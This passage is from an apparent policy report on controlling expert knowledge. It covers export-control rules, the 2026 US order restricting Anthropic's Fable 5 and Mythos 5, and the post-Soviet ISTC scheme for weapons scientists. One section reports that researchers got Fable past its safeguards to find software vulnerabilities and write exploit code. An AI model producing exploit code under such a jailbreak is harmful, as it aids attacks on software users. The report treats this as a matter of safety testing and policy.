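If she had become a permanent resident of Canada before taking the job, the company could probably show her the chip files without a licence. If she later became a permanent resident of the United States, the rule would stop applying to her, although she would know just as much and might have the same contacts in China.

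Unpublished training code matters most for overseeing AI experts, and a company can normally share it freely with a foreign engineer. The Biden administration came closest to changing this in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry covered only finished weights, so it would not have stopped a company from teaching a foreign engineer how to train a model.

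The rule also does little to restrict what she does after she leaves. An older definition of release included applying personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States "to situations abroad", which would have come close to covering tacit knowledge. BIS left this out of the 2016 definition. She would still need permission to tell colleagues in China how to make the chip, but she could use her general judgement about failing experiments there.

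### Licence numbers and audits

BIS processed 942 deemed-export applications in 2021, a small share of the tens of thousands of export applications it handles each year. GAO reported in 2002 that Commerce had approved 822 such applications in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. Companies may apply mainly for people they expect to pass, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the reviews were careless.

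GAO was more worried about what happened after licences were issued. Almost all the licences had security conditions, but Commerce did not regularly visit companies to check whether they followed those conditions. A similar scheme for AI would need funding for inspectors as well as for staff to process applications.

In 2004, Commerce's inspector general warned that someone from a country of concern could avoid the licence requirement by first settling in a friendlier country, because only the latest citizenship or residency counted. The inspector general wanted BIS to consider country of birth as well, which would have treated people as risky because of a country they might have left as infants. Universities and companies objected strongly, and BIS dropped the idea in 2006.

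A broad rule for AI would also create a lot more work. Suppose BIS added frontier training methods to the control list and a fifth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies needed a licence. That would mean about 1,000 applications, more than BIS received for deemed exports of every kind in 2021. The officials reviewing them would need to understand AI research well enough to tell a valuable method from a routine one.

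### Why most AI papers are outside the rule

Published information needs no licence, apart from some encryption software. BIS also excludes fundamental research from its controls. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A paper can qualify if its writers intend to publish it, even if no journal accepts it.

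Work can count as published without appearing in a journal. In official answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the government said that technology or source code in a library open to the public was not under export control, even if it was also sold at a high price. A paper posted online for anyone to read also counts as published.

These exclusions cover the Transformer paper, DeepSeek's description of GRPO and most other published AI methods. A company can also free its own research from control by publishing it, since export law does not generally require officials to review a paper first. If a dangerous method were on the control list, a laboratory that kept it secret could need a licence to show it to a foreign employee, but would need none after posting it online. The exclusions would also cover a brain-like method that somebody working alone discovered and released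 on a website.

Closing this gap would probably lead to a fight over free speech, as export controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence because it classed the program as a munition. He sued in 1995, and the court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech.

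An appeals panel also sided with Bernstein in 1999. It found that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department administered by then, were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on them.

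Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing one program, but would need a licence for the electronic version. A district court ruled against him because it saw the code as mainly a tool for performing a task. In 2000 an appeals court disagreed, because programmers also use source code to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

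Junger's case helps AI researchers who want to publish, but it does not guarantee that they would win. The appeals court accepted that the government can sometimes restrict code because of what it does, and a judge might be more willing to restrict a dangerous AI method than a textbook program. Publishing model weights would be even harder to defend, because people do not write them or read them to learn ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

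### Limits on what Americans may do for foreigners

A government can also restrict the work its own people do for other countries. In October 2022, BIS sought to slow advanced chipmaking in China by requiring American citizens and permanent residents, among others, to get a licence before supporting it. The rule applied even if every machine and document involved came from outside the United States.

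The Dutch company ASML immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and they might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. BIS later exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries, so the rule now mostly affects those at Chinese companies.

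This kind of rule suits tacit knowledge better than the deemed-export rule because officials do not have to show that anyone handed over a listed technology. An American who helps a Chinese factory repair its machines may be breaking the rule even if all the manuals are public. But the rule restricts only people with American ties, so a Chinese researcher who earned a doctorate in California on a student visa and then returned to China would be free to help any laboratory there.

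BIS has already applied a narrow version of such rules to AI. It warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a company based in China if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning does not cover ordinary commercial work, and it is hard to prove that someone knew of a military purpose.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much wider ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. It would probably end a lot of harmless academic cooperation, including work on safety. Like China's exit controls, it wouldn't slow AI development at home.

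### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models and their use, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

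On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before providing either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

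Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the order.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. He gave Anthropic no details of the threat. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

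The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, restricting Fable did little to keep that capability from foreign spies.

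The administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously after Amazon raised the issue, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after it refused to allow some military uses of its models.

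Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence for approved organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again but, oddly, not Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. Lutnick ended the remaining restrictions on 30 June, writing that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

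By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocked more requests that were harmless. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, as part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on releasing future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

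The order was an imprecise way to oversee experts. It ended foreign employees' access to the models, but they still knew how to train similar ones. It also applied to every nationality, so a British safety researcher lost access along with anyone who might have helped Chinese intelligence.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had a stronger legal case with some of Anthropic's staff than with its customers. An employee who works directly with a model's weights has access to the trained system, which is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Customers get answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code.

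BIS had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Members of Congress had also proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick restricted foreigners from all countries by relying on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries.

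The government could answer that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out source code from object code, which a skilled programmer can do with a lot of effort. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code even so, and the essay argues that access to a model therefore probably does not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies have reportedly used distillation on a very large scale.

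Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another argument, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained instructions for making a controlled product. This would be a more natural use of export law, but it would apply to particular answers, while Lutnick's order restricted the whole model.

No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case after the restrictions ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

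The procedure also drew criticism. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies exporting chip equipment to China, but never one this broad. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 export control law sets out for emerging technologies.

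Kessler said in July that the letter did not need approval from other departments, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A company deciding whether to share a new model with foreign staff therefore has to consider what BIS might do as well as what the published rules require.

BIS's next major rule concentrated on hardware. From 19 November 2026 it required a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its controls did not cover providing computing capacity. The new rule also removed the old entry for model weights, so American export law became stricter about renting out computing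 power but still had no general control on knowledge of how to train a model.

### Technology control plans

Companies that employ foreigners near controlled technology usually manage the risk with a technology control plan, which is a written set of rules on which staff may access the technology and how the company keeps others from it. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management support, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-checks.

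At the imaginary chip and AI company, a plan might keep the satellite chip files on a separate server and require a badge to enter the room where the chip team works. The Chinese engineer could keep training language models next door. Her manager would have to make sure nobody discussed the chip in meetings she attended, and someone would check the server's access records from time to time. The company would apply for a licence before moving her to the chip team.

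The arrangement keeps foreign staff employed and costs much less than clearing everyone. It also has to avoid illegal discrimination. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department accused it of requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports for its export checks, although export law treats permanent residents like citizens.

Control plans work best when a company can keep the secret in a separate place. Like graded vetting, they therefore suit model weights better than training methods. BIS justifies licensing foreign staff by saying that "there is no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side. If that is true, a company must either exclude foreign researchers from much of the useful discussion or accept that they will learn what their colleagues know.

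A control plan could have helped Anthropic respond to the June order as it applied to employees, since American employers already have to check whether new staff may work in the country, but it would not have helped with customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, such checks would mean collecting a vast amount of personal information to find a small number of dangerous people.

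### How Britain and Japan handle the problem

Britain checks some foreign students and researchers through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. People from many countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for advanced study or research in sensitive scientific and engineering subjects. The government exempts citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies.

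Under the scheme, officials can act before someone has acquired the skill, because they don't have to identify a controlled document or show that anyone will release it. But they have to judge people early in their careers, when there may be little evidence of what they will do. Someone admitted to study a harmless subject could also move into sensitive work later, and the scheme doesn't cover British citizens.

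In May 2022, Japan extended its deemed-export rule to cover residents with certain ties to foreign governments or organisations. Previously, foreigners generally fell outside the rule once they had been in Japan for six months or started a job there. A university or company may now need a licence to share controlled technology with a resident who also works for a foreign organisation, receives at least 25% of their yearly income from a foreign government, or acts on its instructions.

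The Japanese rule can apply to Japanese citizens too. It would be a better model than the American one for AI companies worried about a long-settled employee with a secret foreign sponsor, and it would cause less trouble for foreign researchers without such ties. But employers mostly learn about these ties by asking staff to declare them, and someone planning to steal a training method would have a strong reason to lie.

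## How the International Science and Technology Center employed weapons scientists, and what it achieved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research, a different approach from restricting experts through travel bans, clearances and export licences. The largest such scheme was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which MIRI's draft treaty cites as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment.

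The Center's officials estimated that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked at several hundred institutes when the Soviet Union broke up, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Many soon lost their state-funded work or much of their pay. *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. PONARS Eurasia notes that by 1996 the nuclear laboratory at Snezhinsk had not paid its staff for more than five months. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire scientists who could no longer support their families.

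The fear had some basis. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, describes interviews in which two people said they knew about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. The reported salary offers were $5,000 a month. One Russian microbiologist said he had received a blunt request to resume developing biological weapons, this time for another country.

### One grant, from proposal to audit

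The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the Center in 1992, but it funded no projects until 1994. Suppose a few years later a team at a Russian biological institute wanted to develop an anticancer drug. The team would write a proposal, and the institute would send it to the Russian government, which had to approve the project and certify which team members had senior weapons experience.

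This step gave Russia a veto. Four biological institutes under its defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the United States could not reach their scientists. These scientists were among those it most wanted to reach, because it did not know what Russia intended to do with its inherited biological weapons capability.

The Center then forwarded the proposal to the donor governments, which decided separately what to fund. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked for political problems, such as an institute's links with Iran. Scientists judged the quality of the research, and reviewers generally recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists had been senior weapons scientists. Officials also looked for military uses. They turned down a proposed rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology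 could launch several warheads.

The check on weapons backgrounds was weak. American officials could not verify a scientist's experience independently, so they relied on the Russian certificate. Russia refused to provide the scientists' CVs, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Institutes that needed money also had a reason to present as many of their staff as possible as former weapons scientists.

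Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow Center and found that 92 met its criteria, but it funded only 31. If the anticancer project was funded, the Center's staff would agree on a detailed work plan with its team. The State Department sometimes asked for an American collaborator or more trips to the West, which gave outsiders more chances to see what the scientists were doing.

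During the project, the scientists filled in timesheets and the institute submitted financial reports every quarter. The Center checked the reports and paid each scientist tax-free, directly into a personal bank account. The institute received no more than 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. These arrangements gave its director little opportunity to divert the scientists' pay.

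The Center's specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute at least once during each project. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with financial reports and looked at experimental results. American defence auditors also carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, 44 of them with technical experts.

These checks found some false claims. A scientist in Ukraine had charged for time he spent in hospital, and repaid the money. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the hours they claimed, so the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute fixed the problem. However, institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them plenty of time to tidy up their records.

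More seriously, the auditors could examine only the work the Center paid for. GAO found that the agreements allowed scientists to continue other research for their institutes, including research on Russian nuclear weapons. The Center also had no right to track scientists after their projects ended.

### Pay, working time and cost

By March 2001, donors had provided $283 million for projects at the Moscow Center. The United States had supplied about 45% of the money, the European Union 35% and Japan 13%. A sister centre in Kiev, which the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine had founded on the same model, had received another $45 million.

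The two centres had employed about 21,000 senior scientists by then, at an average cost of about $15,600 each over seven years, including equipment, overheads and the pay of junior colleagues.

Senior scientists on the Center's grants earned $20 to $22 a day, while the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Someone who worked the maximum of 220 days at $22 would have earned $4,840 in a year, less than Iran was reportedly offering for one month. The Center could therefore succeed only with scientists who preferred to stay at home if they could afford to.

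Few of the scientists worked for the Center full time. The table covers the 6,544 senior scientists who worked on US-funded projects at the two centres in 2000. The last column is based on an assumed pay of $21 a day.

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share | Maximum pay for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% | $1,050 |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% | $2,100 |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% | $3,150 |
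| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% | $4,200 |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% | $4,620 |

If the scientists in each row worked about the middle number of days, their work equaled roughly 2,060 full-time jobs, so the United States was paying for, and able to check, a little less than a third of their working time.

Part-time work could still discourage scientists from moving to Iran, because the grant depended on doing the project in their home country. It did much less to stop them from advising foreign clients during the rest of the year.

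### Schemes that aimed to create permanent jobs

The US Energy Department started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994. The programme paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and companies, hoping their research would lead to products and lasting jobs. It had spent about $309 million by 2007, but much of the money stayed in the United States. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of GAO's 1999 audit, puts that share at 63%.

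The department's Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, was more ambitious. It aimed to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities within five to seven years, at a cost of $550 million (Parrish and Robinson, *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, 2000). Congress doubted this was feasible and provided only $7.5 million of the $30 million the department requested for 2000. The programme ended in September 2006, when the United States and Russia let the agreement behind it expire.

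The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* estimates that the Center and the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention created at most a few thousand jobs, and possibly fewer. Officials could report much larger numbers by counting every scientist who had taken part in a project, so they concentrated on short research contracts. These contracts also suited younger scientists who expected to stay in Russia's weapons complex and were not the most likely to sell their skills abroad.

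Some of the jobs were a poor match for the scientists. For its own conversion projects, the US Defense Department often chose American partners that made simple consumer goods. One scientist said it was like asking the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers.

The American programmes also failed to draw up a joint list of experts, except for some work on biological weapons. Several programmes asked separately to visit the same institutes, which strengthened Russian suspicions that the Americans were there to spy.

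### Ball and Gerber's survey

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) provides the best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' intentions. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in a survey whether they would consider working in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

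About one in five of the scientists said they would go. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, gives the figure as 21%. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing as the others.

Half of the sample had received a Western grant. Another 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Of those with a Western grant, 12% would consider going to one of these countries, compared with 25% of those without one. These two figures average 18.5%, so the 21% for the whole sample presumably comes from a slightly different set of answers.

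The gap of 13 percentage points is large. With a simple random sample of this size, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 19 points. The true uncertainty is greater because Ball and Gerber drew their sample from 20 institutes, and colleagues at the same institute may think alike.

If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of 13 of every 100 recipients. Another 75 would not have considered going even without a grant, and 12 would still consider it. At the science centres' average cost of $15,600 for each senior scientist, changing one mind would have cost about $120,000. This estimate is rough because the survey also counted grants from other Western organisations.

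The grants may not have caused the difference, however, because scientists did not receive them at random. Suppose half of the scientists without family ties would be willing to move to Iran or North Korea, and none of those with family ties would. If half of the scientists without Western grants lacked family ties, but only a quarter of those with grants did, then 25% of the first group and 12.5% of the second would be willing to go, even if the grants had no effect. Researchers can adjust for family ties if they ask about them, but not for traits they did not measure.

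The results for Russian grants are some evidence against this kind of explanation. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same survey, reports that winning a Russian grant did not make scientists less willing to go. If the pattern for Western grants arose simply because better or more settled scientists win competitions, Russian grants should have shown a similar one. But Western grants may also have attracted people who already had friends in Europe or America and disliked the idea of working for Iran.

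The Center chose projects case by case, so researchers could not compare scientists who just qualified for a grant with those who just missed out. A fixed cutoff would have allowed that comparison and made for a fairer test. The International Science Foundation, a charity that George Soros financed, used such a cutoff in 1993, when it offered individual grants to scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988.

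The survey also measured only stated willingness, and many who would "consider" a move would never make one, because they would need a job offer, a way out of Russia and a decision to move their families. Some respondents may have hidden their willingness to work for a hostile state, and others might have exaggerated it to keep Western money coming. Grant recipients had a reason to give a reassuring answer, since the State Department's programme for the Center paid for the survey.

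The survey also missed the people who worked at Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories, because the country's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Its results are therefore more informative about biologists, chemists and physicists elsewhere whose skills might help a weapons programme.

Other answers suggest that scientists stayed in their home countries partly for reasons other than money. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and many felt responsible for how others used their research. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same 602 people, found that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views. A redirection scheme could therefore become harder to run as an older generation with a strong sense of duty retires.

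### Payments to people who had never made weapons

GAO examined payment records for 97 projects in the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention and found in 2007 that 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid, or 54%, did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals.

GAO did not choose the projects at random, so 54% may be too high or too low for the whole programme. The audit also did not cover the Center's own grants, although the Energy Department sent some of its payments through the Center. But the Center's staff told GAO that they could not verify scientists' backgrounds either and relied on the institutes to certify them.

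The list of participants in some projects changed a great deal after officials had approved them. One proposal to look for useful biological compounds named 27 people, but 152 received money. In a Ukrainian project on straw-fired boilers, the department reviewed 18 people and paid 24, only five of whom had been on the original list. Checking names only at the proposal stage therefore missed many of the people who were later paid.

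Officials at American laboratories disputed some of these findings. When an earlier audit reported that 90% of the people on one project had no weapons experience, the officials replied that the scientists had been told not to discuss their past. GAO was not persuaded, because the project's leader and some of his colleagues had declared their weapons experience on payment forms.

Of the same 6,453 people, 972 were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed. Senior officials at Livermore defended paying them, arguing that older colleagues could pass on their expertise. That argument fits the evidence that people learn weapons skills by working together. But if every new colleague of a weapons scientist also qualifies for help, there will always be more people to support.

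GAO interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at ten said the programme's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have moved to the West. The programme was therefore helping weapons institutes keep their staff, which was nearly the opposite of its purpose.

The Energy Department also claimed that its projects had created 2,790 private-sector jobs. It had not checked that number, and 898 of the jobs were part time. One institute had reported 350 jobs, but its staff told the auditors that no more than 160 people were employed, most of them part time.

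### Training foreigners, and the missing count of those who left

Foreign governments could learn from Russian scientists without hiring them, by sending students to Russia. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training". Iranian students learned missile technology at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg until the Russian security service closed the programme in July 1998, after repeated American protests.

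The Center's grants were poorly suited to preventing this. They paid scientists at weapons institutes, while much of the teaching took place at technical universities. A professor could also work on a Center project for 50 days a year and teach foreign missile engineers for the rest of it. Parrish and Robinson recommended educating universities about weapons controls, after talks with staff at another leading technical university showed that they understood the subject poorly.

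Some experts worked abroad. The Russian security service said in 1998 that two air-defence companies had used false documents to send staff to Iran. Chinese sources reported that Ukrainian experts helped with North Korea's missile launch that August. These accusations and isolated cases suggest that any leak was small but included people with useful skills.

Nobody knows how many weapons scientists left for such countries. The State Department could not say what share of the original scientists it had reached. The 9,700 senior scientists on its projects by the end of 2000 were between about an eighth and a third of the total, depending on the estimate used. Directors of some institutes said about half of their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, though most of those who left were junior scientists, technicians and support workers.

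Figures for scientists in general suggest that most who left research stayed in Russia. *International scientific migrations* cites surveys that found that for every researcher who emigrated, ten left science for other work inside the country. Germany, Israel and the United States took about 96% of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993. These figures cover only permanent moves, so they would not include an engineer who spent six months in Tehran.

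Schweitzer similarly wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. An expert who becomes a trader gradually loses touch with weapons work without costing a foreign government anything. But a former weapons designer whose business is failing might be more open to an Iranian offer than one who has a grant.

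Parrish and Robinson give the Center and similar programmes some of the credit for the lack of a mass departure, but the timing is a reason to doubt that the programmes deserve most of it. Russian science lost three-quarters of its state funding between 1991 and 1994. The two centres used American money to employ 114 senior scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995, and the number did not pass 5,000 until 1998. If scientists had been eager to work for Iran or North Korea, many could have left before receiving a grant.

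European and Japanese grants helped other scientists in those early years, and the prospect of a grant may have persuaded some people to wait. Russia also still restricted travel by people who knew secrets. The Center's officials admitted they could not prove how much of the result was due to their work.

### Russia's withdrawal and the move to Astana

The case for the grants weakened as Russia became richer. Its economy grew by about 6% a year from 1998 to 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said their scientists received regular salaries and were unlikely to move to countries of concern. One Ukrainian institute had just completed a $500,000 renovation that included a marble foyer. A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that his country's scientists no longer posed a risk.

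The State Department had planned for institutes to leave its programme once they could pay their staff and attract other funding. According to White House figures, bringing one institute to that point cost $822,000 in 2004. The Energy Department had no such plan for its own programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, and was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help.

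In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the Center. By then Russia could pay its own scientists, and it wanted more secrecy around their work than the Center's rules allowed. Those rules, which Russia had accepted when it badly needed the money, let foreign staff enter institutes and interview employees in private.

Some people in the United States had also turned against the scheme. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said the Center's support for weapons institutes had probably undone any good it did. Another expert in the same article replied that Russian weapons institutes were a much smaller threat than the programmes of Iran and North Korea. They disagreed partly about which danger mattered more, because a grant that kept a designer in Snezhinsk made a new nuclear power less likely but also helped Russia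 keep its designers.

The Center moved to Nazarbayev University in Astana, Kazakhstan, in 2015. It still runs projects, and scientists from nearly 60 countries have taken part in its activities. But it no longer has access to Russia, which inherited most of the Soviet weapons complex. If Russia's economy collapsed again, donors would have to negotiate a new agreement before they could help its scientists.

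### The conditions that made redirection possible

The Center could offer scientists five times the average Russian wage for only about $21 a day because pay had collapsed and the Russian state had stopped competing for its own experts. Once wages recovered, the same grant no longer gave scientists a reason to change their plans. Leading AI companies, by contrast, already pay very large sums to hire researchers.

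The donors also knew where to find the weapons scientists, because the Soviet government had concentrated them in several hundred institutes, each with a director who could put together a team. Even so, the donors often could not tell which team members had worked on weapons. Governments could find the staff of frontier AI companies in much the same way, but a neuroscientist working towards brain-like AI might have no past project for anyone to certify.

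Part-time grants would also provide less protection in AI, because a researcher who needed only a gaming graphics card could continue prohibited work between paid projects. A Soviet bomb designer who spent 50 days on a civilian project could not make plutonium at home on other days.

Finally, the Center needed the consent of the scientists' own government. Russia consented because it could not afford to employ the scientists and did not want them to leave. The United States and China both want their AI researchers to keep working on frontier models, so neither has a similar reason to let foreigners pay those researchers to do something else. A treaty restricting the research could create such a reason, but either government could still withdraw its consent, as Russia did.

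A government can also withdraw its consent in a way that endangers the scientists. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026) says that Russia now regularly prosecutes scientists for treason over ordinary work such as publishing internationally or cooperating with foreign colleagues. A Russian scientist who accepted a Western grant today could risk prison.

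## What it would cost to keep AI researchers in approved institutions

Unlike the Moscow Center, a government that wanted to move frontier AI researchers into approved work would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world for people who often earn more than $1 million a year. The total cost would still be small compared with what those companies spend on data centres, and finding the money would be easier than making the scheme work.

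### What AI companies pay

The leading companies usually pay staff a salary and a larger amount in equity (shares or rights to shares). Anthropic's costs are the best documented because the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees from July to September, as Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About $1.1 billion of that was equity, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $1.3 million per person over a full year, including about $830,000 in equity.

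The true average is probably much higher, because Anthropic also gives staff restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that mostly take four years to earn in full. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company had not yet counted the cost of these units because they also depend on the stock-market listing. Anthropic expects to record $8.2 billion on the day it lists and another $24.1 billion over about two years. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, the second amount adds roughly $2.3 million per person per year, which would bring the average to about $3.6 million. This estimate is rough because the founders hold some of the units and the staff include salespeople as well as researchers.

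OpenAI's equity awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, a record for a technology start-up (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The awards went to about 4,000 people and equalled 46.2% of the company's revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Employees receive these awards in addition to their salaries, and CTech reports that some research and engineering staff also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

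The table adds advertised salaries from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, an early 2025 figure from Brookings, reports of American pay collected in 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026), and Chinese pay from 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. The dollar equivalents use a rate of seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Reported pay | What the figure counts |
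|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff software engineers | $350,000 to $850,000 a year | Advertised base salary |
| All Anthropic employees, mid-2026 | About $1.3 million a year | Salary and part of the equity |
| All OpenAI employees, 2025 | $1.5 million a year | Equity only |
| Senior Google DeepMind researchers | $500,000 to $2 million a year | Annual pay |
| Standout researchers at US companies, early 2025 | $5 million or more a year | Whole package |
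| The most sought-after researchers | Up to $300 million | Whole package over four years |
| Ordinary model researchers at large Chinese companies | 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($290,000 to $430,000) | Whole package |

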